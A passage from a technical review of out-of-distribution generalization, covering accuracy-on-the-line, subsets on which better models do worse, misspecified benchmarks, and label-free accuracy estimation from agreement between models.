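|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 7% | 12.2% | 15.3% |
| 18.5% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| 50% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| 80% | 34.8% | 18.2% |

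The two models' lines cross where 0.05 = 0.27t, at t ≈ 0.19. For larger t, the model with the worse ID score is the better choice.

Across many models, the same formula can produce a line, a cloud or an inverse trend. Suppose that reliance on the cue is unrelated to source error, and that its standard deviation across models is k times that of source error. In raw error rates, the R² between source error and new error is then 1/(1 + k²t²), where t is the share of questions on which the cue misleads. If k is 2, R² is 0.96 when t is 10%, 0.50 when it is 50% and 0.28 when it is 80%. If models with lower source error tend to rely more on the cue, as A does, the trend becomes inverse once t is large enough.

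Models' measured reliance on spurious features predicted some real failures well. Photographs with handwritten stickers naming absent objects misled some models much more than others. Among nine models that the researchers had not used to design the reliance score, reliance on pasted words had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the effect of the stickers.

Mohammad and Younis then recorded their predictions before testing 21 models on new images, with questions that were misleading 80% of the time. On Objects365 and OpenImages, two large photograph collections, the model with the lowest source error had an error of 30.4%, compared with 18.8% for the model their score selected. They had also predicted an improvement on COCO, the collection they used to measure source error and reliance, but the errors there were 6.6% and 6.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

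The score did not help on COCO because the misleading questions there were easy. All 21 models answered about 70% of them correctly, compared with 31% on OpenImages and 35% to 41% on Objects365. On the new COCO images, the score predicted an average error of about 35%, but the actual figure was 7.7%. The same share of misleading questions can therefore lower accuracy by very different amounts in different collections, so the score is better for ranking models than for predicting their accuracy.

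Even the success on the other two collections did not require a score that depends on the new data, because the score selected the model with the fewest false "yes" answers on the hardest part of an existing hallucination benchmark. Over a wider range of 78 test sets, though, always choosing that model gave an average error 4.4 points above the best available, compared with 2.2 for the score. The detector also needed 650 labelled questions from each of the two collections, and comparing the models directly on that many labelled questions from the test sets would have worked almost as well.

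Misleading questions are far more common in these tests than among the questions people usually ask. In one collection of questions people wrote about photographs, only 6.7% of those about whether an object was present were misleading. At that rate, model A in the example would still be the better choice. The ranking is more likely to change in uses such as building inspection, where many questions are about safety equipment that should be there but may be missing.

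## Re-analysis of benchmarks example by example

In the tests of vision-language models, the best choice of model depended on the share of misleading questions. Any test set can mix examples that better models get right more often with examples they get right less often, and its average accuracy then depends on the proportion of each. The table shows an invented OOD test set of 100 examples.

| Model | ID accuracy | Correct among the 70 examples where better models do better | Correct among the 30 examples where better models do worse | OOD accuracy |
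|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 42 | 24 | 66% |
| B | 80% | 53 | 18 | 71% |
| C | 90% | 64 | 12 | 76% |

OOD accuracy rises by 5 points from each model to the next, so the models lie exactly on a rising line. Across the same models, accuracy on the 30 examples halves, from 80% to 40%. A plot of average accuracy cannot show this decline. A random sample of the test set would not show it either, since it would contain both kinds of example in about the same proportions as the full set.

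### Accuracy on a single image

In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy on one image at a time. A single network is either right or wrong about an image, so they trained collections of networks, using training time to vary overall accuracy. At each level of overall accuracy, they calculated how often the networks classified the image correctly. They call the resulting curve the image's accuracy profile and sort profiles into four types.

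| Type | Accuracy on the image as overall accuracy rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | High throughout | A shed painted as a school bus |
| Hard | Low throughout | Some ambiguous or mislabelled images |
| Compatible | Rises at about the same rate | One photograph of a dog |
| Non-monotone | Falls over part of the range | A Dalmatian with a soccer ball |

Only the more accurate networks detect the soccer ball, which draws some of their predictions away from the correct label, "Dalmatian".

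ImageNet and ImageNetV2 both contain many compatible images, which fits the precise line relating accuracy on the two. The sketches, the artistic renditions and ImageNet-A contain far fewer. Kaplun and colleagues prove that, under Recht and colleagues' theory of a single skill level, a more skilled classifier is at least as likely to be right about every image. Non-monotone images contradict this and make up a noticeable share of standard datasets, so the theory is wrong about many individual images, though it may still describe averages.

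Kaplun and colleagues then built a test set, CIFAR-10-Neg, from CINIC-10 images with falling profiles. A wrong label also produces a falling profile, because better models are less likely to predict it. To remove mislabeled images, they kept only those that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and chose the 100 images in each category whose profiles fell the most.

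As networks trained from scratch improved from 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by about 20 points. The images were selected so that ResNet-18 would show this decline, but DenseNet-121, which played no part in the selection, showed it too. In Miller and colleagues' survey, accuracy on CINIC-10 as a whole followed a nearly perfect line, so such a line can coexist with a sizeable group of correctly labelled images on which better models do worse.

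Among pretrained models, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg rises with accuracy on CIFAR-10. For CLIP this is partly because the filter kept only images that a CLIP model classified correctly. But the trend also rose for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 after pretraining on ImageNet. The decline therefore depends on how networks learn from CIFAR-10 alone, and is not a fixed property of the images.

### Searching benchmarks for inverse subsets

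CIFAR-10-Neg is small, and its creators took only the most extreme images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, asked how much of an existing benchmark could show an inverse trend. Their method, OODSelect, starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per OOD example. An entry is 1 if the model classifies the example correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A list of numbers, s, marks each example as selected (1) or not (0). For a chosen subset size S, OODSelect looks for the s that minimizes:

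correlation between Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) and Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the selected examples)

The models and their ID accuracies stay the same throughout, and only the choice of OOD examples changes.

Nobody could try every subset. The number of ways to choose 1,000 examples out of 6,122 has more than 1,000 digits. Adding the best example at each step is also unreliable, because an example's effect on the correlation depends on which others are already in the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore relax the problem, letting each entry of s take any value between 0 and 1, and minimize:

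correlation + λ × (S − sum of the entries of s)²

The second term penalizes subsets of the wrong size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Small changes in s now cause small changes in the total, so gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, can adjust all the entries of s together, and they end up close to 0 or 1. The result may not be the best possible subset, so a larger inverse subset could exist.

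The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with architectures from AlexNet (2012) to recent vision transformers. They used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to choose among versions of the selection, and the remaining 20% to calculate the correlations they report.

For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Terra Incognita consists of wildlife photographs, with three camera locations for training and a fourth for testing. VLCS combines four photograph collections, with LabelMe as the new source. Rank correlation is less sensitive to a few models with extreme accuracies.

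| New data | Correlation on all examples | Largest inverse subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
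| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS sketches | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives a stronger result for the X-rays, with the correlation falling from 0.86 on all the images to −0.60 on the 55,000. The difference matters little, because the appendix also gives correlations of −0.83 for 50,000 images and −0.97 for 40,000, with rank correlations at least as strong.

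Several other results are less secure. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlation leaves their conclusions unchanged, which is true for the X-rays and the comments. But at hospital 5 and on the PACS sketches, the rank correlation is positive, so a minority of unusual models probably produces the negative correlation. The headline correlation for Terra Incognita is −0.77 on 1,000 photographs, but the rank correlation is only −0.22. PACS yielded very little by either measure, and the correlation had reached zero by 750 sketches, less than a fifth of the set.

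In the X-ray result, the overall trend rises even though accuracy falls on 55,000 of the images, or 77%. For every point of accuracy that a better model loses on those images, it must therefore gain more than 3.3 points on the other 16,433. The correlation of −0.97 measures how consistently accuracy falls on the 55,000, but not how steeply.

### Random and difficult subsets

Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with two other kinds of subset of the same size. Random subsets kept the rising trend, except for some very small ones whose correlations were weak. Subsets of the examples that models misclassified most often usually had a correlation near zero, so the researchers conclude that OODSelect does more than collect difficult examples.

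That comparison is weaker than it looks. For the 1,000 most misclassified X-rays, the correlation is exactly 0.00, probably because almost every model got all of them wrong, which leaves no differences between models to correlate. Some larger sets of difficult examples did show an inverse trend. At hospital 5, the 2,500 most misclassified patches had a correlation of −0.48 and a rank correlation of −0.74. The OODSelect subset of the same size had a correlation of −0.61 and a rank correlation of 0.26, so difficulty alone accounts for much of the inverse trend there.

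### What the selected examples had in common

In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. The photographs left out were more like the training data, showing, for example, bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. This suggests that better models relied on daylight or a clear view of the animal.

The X-rays come with medical and demographic records, so they can be compared more systematically. The category "Pleural Other", which covers some conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. The selected images also differed in sex, race and the presence of support devices. These differences are statistically significant, but even small differences would be in a sample this large, and a gap of 7 points doesn't show which feature misleads the models.

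For datasets without such records, Salaudeen and colleagues ran a separate search for each subset size and checked whether the searches found the same examples. The results overlapped much more than they would by chance. They also asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart. The answers for Terra Incognita included frost, motion blur and glare, which are plausible, but those for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, included "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers call this approach inconsistent.

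When the researchers instead chose the OOD images whose CLIP vectors were furthest from those of the training images, the correlation was often positive, so the selected images are not simply the least familiar ones.

For zero-shot vision-language models, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data were positively correlated on the selected subsets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tissue slides. This resembles the effect of pretraining on CIFAR-10-Neg, but Salaudeen and colleagues caution against treating the correlation as evidence of robustness. These models had not trained specifically on either source, so both may have been new to them. The datasets are public, so the models may instead have seen both.

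### Whether an inverse subset implies a spurious feature

OODSelect chooses examples because they show an inverse trend, so finding that trend among the models used for selection is not evidence of a real effect. Even if better models did at least as well on every example in a dataset, some of them would miss a few examples by chance, and the search would select those examples. Other models would make different chance errors, so their correlation on the same subset should be zero or above. It stayed negative for the held-out models, which is good evidence that better models really do worse on the selected examples.

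However, the researchers split the models at random, so the held-out models resembled the others. The same network design could appear on both sides of the split with different settings. In a stricter test, they kept whole model families apart, for example by selecting with ResNets and testing on vision transformers. The inverse trend on the X-rays weakened but did not disappear.

Testing on held-out models cannot show why the trend is inverse. The obvious control is a dataset known to have no spurious features, but the paper does not include one. A theorem in its appendix shows that adding one example to a subset of S examples changes the correlation by at most a constant divided by S + 1, so a handful of odd examples cannot reverse the trend in a large subset. The theorem applies whatever makes the examples unusual, however, so it doesn't distinguish spurious features from other causes.

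A dataset without spurious features could still contain a large inverse subset. Suppose 80% of the comments in a dataset are harmless and the rest are toxic. A useless model that labels every comment harmless scores 80% overall and 100% on the harmless comments. A better model might get 95% of the harmless comments and 80% of the toxic ones right, or 92% overall. It does worse than the useless model on the harmless comments, which are 80% of the data. The same inverse trend would appear in held-out models, because any model that learns to detect toxic comments is likely to raise some false alarms.

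Images without any abnormal finding made up 39% of the selection and 38% of the full set, so an excess of one class does not explain the X-ray result. Inconsistent labels might explain part of it. The X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines, so annotators might label the same image "finding" in one collection and "no finding" in another. A model that learned the guidelines used for its training data more accurately would then do worse on such images. Kaplun and colleagues filtered out images with doubtful labels for a similar reason, but OODSelect does not.

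An inverse subset is therefore a good reason to look for a spurious feature, but it doesn't prove that one exists. In an early version of the abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of aggregation. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they changed this to "can be", which fits the evidence better.

### Benchmarks that cannot reveal spurious features

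Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark that shows accuracy on the line cannot test whether a method avoids spurious features.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the argument with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients in one dataset already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A model that relies on the tube would miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. It would still do well on images from another hospital if most of the patients there also had tubes, so testing it on that new source would not reveal the problem.

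Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified. In a well-specified benchmark, a model that ignores the spurious features does better on the new data than one that uses everything it can learn from the old data. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, had already explained that this requires the link between the spurious features and the label to reverse or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

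A simple example shows how weak is weak enough. Suppose a stable feature x and a spurious feature z each have class centres at +1 and −1 in the training source, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. The best classifier adds the two and answers with the sign of the total. Its ID accuracy is Φ(√2), or 92.1%, compared with Φ(1), or 84.1%, for a classifier that uses only x. In the new source, x is unchanged but the centres of z move to +k and −k. The OOD accuracy of the classifier that uses both is then:

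Φ((1 + k)/√2)

| Spurious feature in the new source | k | Accuracy using both features | Accuracy using only x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Half as strong | 0.5 | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Uninformative | 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Reversed | −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% |

Using z does harm only when k is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If z becomes only half as strong, a method that successfully ignores it scores lower than standard training, so the benchmark would penalize the behaviour it is meant to reward.

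Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets their conditions. In the example with k = 0, learning to use z raises ID accuracy by 8 points and lowers OOD accuracy by about the same amount. A benchmark with a clear line therefore does not meet the conditions. The lack of a line doesn't show that a benchmark meets them, because near-duplicate images and noisy labels can also destroy a line. Choosing benchmarks for their lack of a trend could thus favour badly made ones.

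### Which benchmarks pass

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined datasets from WILDS and from DomainBed, the test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020. Most still showed accuracy on the line, and only a few were well specified. This may explain why specialised algorithms did no better than standard training in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments. If relying on spurious features doesn't lower accuracy on the test data, an algorithm gains nothing by avoiding them. On Waterbirds, where the background is known to mislead, the method by Jo and colleagues did much better than standard training in the worst group.

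*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests another explanation, that harmful features might be present in the DomainBed datasets but too difficult for current algorithms to isolate. It contrasts these datasets, where the changes are subtler and involve many features at once, with Waterbirds, coloured digits and celebrity photographs, where the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly.

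The coloured-digits benchmark in the same paper is an example of one that passes. With 500 training images, a model that saw the digits in grey had an OOD accuracy of 82.0%, while standard training on the coloured digits reached 69.0%. With 2,000 images, the figures were 93.0% and 90.0%. Ignoring colour helped in both cases, but the advantage shrank from 13 points to 3, so the amount of training data affects how clearly a benchmark separates the two kinds of model.

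The coloured digits and Waterbirds are artificial. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend finding well-specified benchmarks in real data by looking for events that disrupt established patterns, such as a pandemic. They also advise against averaging results across datasets, because this can hide the few where methods differ.

### How often harmful features should appear

One reply is that a benchmark drawn from real shifts should contain harmful features about as often as users will meet them. On this view, which the OODSelect paper attributes to Wenzel and colleagues, a correlation that still holds across the new data as a whole is not spurious, and a model that uses it makes fewer errors in total. A benchmark built to lower that model's score would underestimate its accuracy in use. For example, the hallucination tests contain many misleading questions, so they greatly exaggerate the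 error rate on the questions people usually ask.

Salaudeen and colleagues answer that some harmful correlations are widespread. An association between gender and occupation may hold in both old and new data, so a recommendation system that relies on it will score well on both. The system will still make worse recommendations for people who don't fit the pattern, and a larger benchmark of the same kind would not reveal this.

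The two positions concern different uses of a benchmark. A hospital that wants to know how many errors a model will make next year needs test images in their natural proportions, and a rising line on such images is useful evidence. A researcher who claims that an algorithm ignores chest tubes needs images that show the tube without the disease or the disease without the tube, however rare they are. The hospital needs some of those images too, because average accuracy doesn't show whether the errors fall mainly on untreated patients.

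## Predicting accuracy without labels from agreement between models

Fitting the accuracy line requires labelled OOD data, but a hospital with such labels could measure its own model's accuracy directly, without the line. Unlabelled images are usually much easier to get.

In 2022, Baek and colleagues found that unlabelled images are often enough to estimate the line. Their method uses agreement, the share of examples on which two models give the same prediction. They found that plotting OOD agreement between neural networks against ID agreement often gives nearly the same line as plotting OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, and called this agreement on the line.

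No method can predict accuracy without labels for every shift. If pathologists at the new hospital adopt a stricter definition of tumour, accuracy changes even though the images and every model's answers stay the same. Any such method therefore has to assume something about the shift or the models.

### Two lines that nearly coincide

Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 distribution shifts. For pairs of models, they plotted in-distribution agreement against out-of-distribution agreement on probit axes, then compared the result with the usual plot of accuracy.

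| New data | Slope: accuracy | Slope: agreement | Intercept: accuracy | Intercept: agreement | R²: accuracy | R²: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.228 | −0.239 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
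| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | −0.289 | −0.266 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| iWildCam wildlife photographs | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 tissue slides | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

They describe three properties. First, when accuracy has a strong linear trend (R² of at least 0.95), agreement does too. Second, the two lines then have almost the same slope and intercept. Third, when the accuracy trend is weak (R² of 0.75 or less), the agreement trend is also weak. The third property matters because it would let a user check, without labels, whether accuracy is on the line. It has the least support in the table, where only the wildlife photographs and the tissue slides have weak trends.

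Agreement and accuracy need not match in this way, because two models can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose two models each answer 70% of the same yes-or-no questions correctly. They agree 100% of the time if they make the same mistakes, 58% if their mistakes are independent and only 40% if they never make the same mistake. Earlier studies found that, on familiar data, two networks of the same design trained from different random seeds agree about as often as they are right. Agreement on the line also holds for networks of different designs, inaccurate networks, and pairs whose agreement differs from their accuracy.

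Baek and colleagues found that the agreement line matched the accuracy line only among neural networks, and they did not establish why. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, nearest neighbours, random forests and linear models fell on the same accuracy line as the neural networks, but the agreement line for pairs of models within each of these families had a different slope or intercept. Random-feature models came closer to matching on some shifts, including CIFAR-10.2.

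### From agreement to predicted accuracy

The simpler of their two algorithms, ALine-S, fits a line to the agreement of all pairs of models and uses it to predict each model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. For the satellite images, the agreement line has a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. A model with 60% ID accuracy has a probit of 0.253. Multiplying by 0.954 and subtracting 0.121 gives 0.121, which converts back to an accuracy of 54.8%. The accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 53.1%, so the prediction without labels is 1.7 points higher in this case.

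The error is in the same direction on all six shifts with strong trends, where the agreement line gives a higher prediction than the accuracy line for any model with an ID accuracy above about 62%. ALine-S therefore slightly overestimates their OOD accuracy even where it works.

ALine-S uses a model's agreement with the others only to help fit the line. The second algorithm, ALine-D, also uses it to adjust the prediction for that model. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, any pair of models satisfies this equation, with every quantity in probit units:

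average OOD accuracy = OOD agreement + slope × (average ID accuracy − ID agreement)

The user can calculate everything on the right side of the equation without OOD labels. Ten models form 45 pairs, which gives 45 equations for ten unknown OOD accuracies. ALine-D uses least squares to find the ten values that best fit all the equations. It needs at least three models.

The equations amount to a correction to ALine-S. Suppose one satellite model's OOD agreement with every other model is 0.1 probit units below the line, while all the other pairs are on it. The average in each equation involving that model is then 0.1 too low. The other model's accuracy needs no correction, so ALine-D lowers the first model's estimate by 0.2. If that model has 60% ID accuracy, its predicted OOD accuracy falls from 54.8% to 46.8%. This can help when models scatter around the line, provided the less accurate ones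 also disagree more with the rest. If all the models start making the same new mistake, their agreement stays high and ALine-D doesn't correct for it.

### Errors against rival methods

Most rival methods use a model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its preferred answer. Average confidence (AC) estimates accuracy as the mean of these probabilities on the new data. Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from ID accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a threshold on the familiar data. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, the threshold is the confidence score that 90% of the ID examples exceed, and the estimate is the share of new examples above it. Another rival, naive agreement, assumes that accuracy equals agreement.

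The table gives the average error in percentage points. The last column shows whichever of the four rivals did best.

| New data | ALine-S | ALine-D | Naive agreement | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 5.98 | 1.21 (ATC) |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 5.42 | 4.35 (ATC) |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 6.70 | 1.14 (ATC) |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.75 | 1.45 | 3.47 | 1.78 (ATC) |
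| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.97 | 1.32 | 2.57 | 1.31 (ATC) |
| CIFAR-10 with changed colour saturation | 0.77 | 0.41 | 4.14 | 0.69 (ATC) |
| FMoW satellite images | 1.44 | 1.30 | 8.99 | 1.53 (ATC) |
| RxRx1 cell images from new experiments | 0.52 | 0.27 | 8.69 | 0.75 (DoC) |
| Camelyon17 tissue slides | 8.31 | 5.47 | 6.79 | 6.79 (naive agreement) |
| iWildCam wildlife photographs | 6.01 | 4.95 | 7.35 | 4.46 (AC) |

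ALine-D had the lowest error on seven of the ten shifts, though it often beat ATC by only a fraction of a point. Its advantage was larger for inaccurate models, whose OOD accuracy ATC predicts poorly. Baek and colleagues write that ALine-D beats earlier methods even where accuracy is not on the line. It did so on the tissue slides, but average confidence did slightly better on the wildlife photographs.

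A user with only one model can save copies of it during training and treat them as the collection. For a ResNet-18 saved every five epochs on CIFAR-10, ALine-D's average error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1. For a ResNet-50 saved after every epoch on ImageNet, it was 3.61 points on ImageNetV2. Both errors are nearly twice as large as with independently trained models, but saving the copies adds almost no computation.

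When agreement was on the line, fewer than 15 models were usually enough to estimate accuracy well. On the foggy images, the error was below 1.8 points with three models and did not fall as more were added. Mixing architectures improved the estimates on CIFAR-10.1 and the foggy images, but on the satellite images, ten networks with the same architecture gave better estimates than ten with different architectures.

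The method also works for some scores other than accuracy. For 99 question-answering models tested on Amazon reviews, Baek and colleagues measured agreement between two models as the F1 score of one model's answers when the other's were treated as correct. This F1 agreement had an R² of 0.94, and ALine-D's predictions of the true F1 scores were off by 2.8 points on average.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

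Predicting accuracy from agreement requires models that disagree enough on new data. Foundation models, large pretrained models such as CLIP and GPT-2, usually need only light fine-tuning for a task. Several copies fine-tuned from the same weights might therefore give almost the same answers on new data, right or wrong. Their agreement on that data would then be too high, and so would the predicted accuracy.

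Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested three ways to make the copies differ. They varied one thing at a time: the random starting weights of the last layer, the order of the training examples, or the random 10% of the training data each copy used. They also trained the copies for different lengths of time to get a range of accuracies. The table shows ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so a prediction of 63% for a model that scores 60% is a 5% error.

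| What differed between copies | Altered CIFAR-10 images | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Only random starting weights in the last layer reliably made the agreement and accuracy lines match. With the other two methods, agreement still followed a straight line, but one too close to the diagonal. For networks trained from scratch for up to 200 epochs, any of the three methods made the lines match. Saxena and colleagues offer no theory of why the last layer matters so much.

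Their image models were linear classifiers on CLIP's features, and the accuracy and agreement lines matched. The linear models that failed in the 2022 study worked directly on pixels. The property therefore isn't limited to fully trained neural networks, and it seems to depend on the features as well as the type of classifier.

The method also worked with collections of different language models. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and several others shared one accuracy line on question answering, and their agreement followed it closely. ALine-D's error in predicting accuracy was 3.6% on both Reddit and Amazon, compared with 9.2% and 7.3% for the best competing method. For CLIP classifiers on ImageNetV2, however, ATC's error was 3.0%, compared with 8.4% for ALine-D.

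The method was unreliable for pretrained models without fine-tuning. Across saved copies of the language model OLMo-7B, neither zero-shot F1 scores nor F1 agreement showed a strong linear trend.

### A theory of when the lines match

Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, analysed the question in random-feature models, where Tripuraneni and colleagues had derived a line for error. These models predict numbers, so their disagreement is the average squared difference between two models' predictions. The table applies to models that have more random features than training examples and are trained without a penalty on large weights, as the number of features varies.

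| What differs between the two models | Relation between ID and OOD disagreement |
|---|---|
| Random features and training data | Exact line with the same slope as the error line |
| Random features only | Exact line with the same slope, passing through zero |
| Training data only | No line |

A penalty on large weights makes the lines approximate, and with fewer features than training examples there is no line. The result for models that share their random features loosely resembles the problem with fine-tuned copies trained on different data subsets, which also shared their features. The fine-tuned copies differ in that they did have a straight agreement line, though with the wrong slope, and in that randomizing the last layer rather than the features fixed the problem.

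In this theory, the two lines have the same slope but can have different intercepts. The slope depends on how the inputs vary in the old and new data, which can be measured from unlabelled examples. The intercept of the error line also depends on how noisy the labels are, and measuring that noise requires labels. Agreement could therefore correctly predict how much better one model is than another but overestimate, or underestimate, every model's error.

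Lee and colleagues then trained random-feature models on real images. Disagreement followed a straight line on altered CIFAR-10 images, foggy images from a small version of ImageNet, and Camelyon17, but error had no clear linear trend on the last two. They attribute the lack of a trend to a change in the relation between images and labels, which does not affect disagreement. This explanation is plausible in general but less convincing for fog, which doesn't change what a photograph shows.

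Whatever the cause, a user who looked only at disagreement would have wrongly concluded that error was on the line. On Camelyon17, by contrast, Baek and colleagues found that agreement scattered along with accuracy. They tested neural networks and measured accuracy instead of squared error, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the two results do show that accuracy can scatter without agreement scattering too.

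### When models share their mistakes

Spurious features cause a more practical problem because they can keep agreement between models high while accuracy falls. If several models have learned that waterbirds appear on water, they will all tend to call a waterbird on land a landbird. *Accuracy on the Curve* compared agreement and accuracy on six datasets. The two followed almost the same curve on the three datasets without spurious features, but the agreement curve was consistently higher on the three with them, so predictions based on agreement would overestimate accuracy there.

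*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, October 2025), the broadest test since then, compared ten prediction methods on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy, which shows whether a method can identify the better models but is unaffected if the method overestimates every model equally. A method counted as effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7. The agreement method was effective on 20 datasets, more than any other method, and ATC was effective on 19.

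| New data | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| FMoW satellite images | 0.859 | 0.964 |
| iWildCam wildlife photographs | 0.508 | 0.669 |
| Waterbirds | 0.473 | 0.219 |
| CelebA (blond hair in portraits) | 0.162 | 0.392 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | −0.530 | 0.052 |
| Camelyon17 tissue slides | −0.637 | 0.296 |

A negative correlation means that choosing the model with the highest predicted accuracy would be worse than choosing at random. On Camelyon17, the agreement method ranked models in roughly the wrong order, although ALine-D had the lowest average error there in 2022. The two studies used different models, but their results are compatible in principle, because predictions can be within a few points of the truth on average and still rank the models wrongly.

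No method was effective on more than one of the benchmark's three datasets with subpopulation shifts (Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert). These tests are extreme because their OOD data contain only the group on which models usually do worst, such as waterbirds on land, and every image in that group has the same correct label. In a yes-or-no task, two models with independent errors agree 68% of the time whether both are 80% accurate or both are 20% accurate. So when accuracy is below 50%, agreement can rise as models get worse.

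Yu and colleagues checked whether testing on a single category was enough to cause the failure. They applied five of the methods separately to each of the seven categories in PACS, where there is no strong spurious correlation. The agreement method's correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, so they conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failure. The comparison is imperfect because two wrong models must give the same answer when there are only two categories, but not when there are seven.

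*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found the same problem when it tested two earlier, related label-free estimators on a group of language models. Both ranked the models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97 between estimated and true accuracy, but they overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 14 points for one estimator and 10 for the other. The comparison involved no distribution shift, so unfamiliar data is not the only cause of overestimates.

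Detecting the examples on which models agree but are wrong would help, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that this is only partly possible without labels. Its best label-free scores had AUCs of 0.71 and 0.77 in two settings (0.5 is chance). Detectors trained on labels from other datasets did worse, at 0.64 and 0.66.

### Estimates that need only one model

Some newer methods do not use agreement. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) predicts accuracy from a classifier's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. The conversion discards some information, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. ALSA places reference points, called anchors, among the logits of labelled ID examples. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that a nearby prediction is correct, and its effect fades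 with distance. Training adjusts the anchors until the estimates fit the classifier's actual successes and mistakes on the ID data. The predicted accuracy is the average estimated chance over the unlabelled new examples.

Liu and colleagues tested two versions, which differ in how an anchor's effect fades. The table gives average errors in points.

| New data | ALSA, Gaussian version | ALSA, exponential version | ATC |
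|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.22 | 2.83 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 4.19 | 0.61 | 4.59 |
| ImageNetV2 | 3.22 | 4.07 | 0.75 |
| Waterbirds | 0.54 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Office-31 (objects photographed in different settings) | 7.77 | 8.35 | 41.55 |

ALSA avoided the very large errors that ATC made on Office-31, but it was worse on ImageNetV2. On CIFAR-10.2, one version of ALSA had almost seven times the error of the other, and a user without labels couldn't know which to choose. On Waterbirds, plain average confidence was off by only 0.78 points, which suggests that the shift was much milder than a shift to the worst group alone. ALSA's low error in the same test therefore doesn't contradict ODP-Bench.

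The comparison included no agreement-based method, so it doesn't show whether ALSA is better than ALine-D. ALSA has the advantage of needing only one model, but it learns which outputs are likely to be wrong from mistakes on familiar data, where a spurious feature causes few mistakes.

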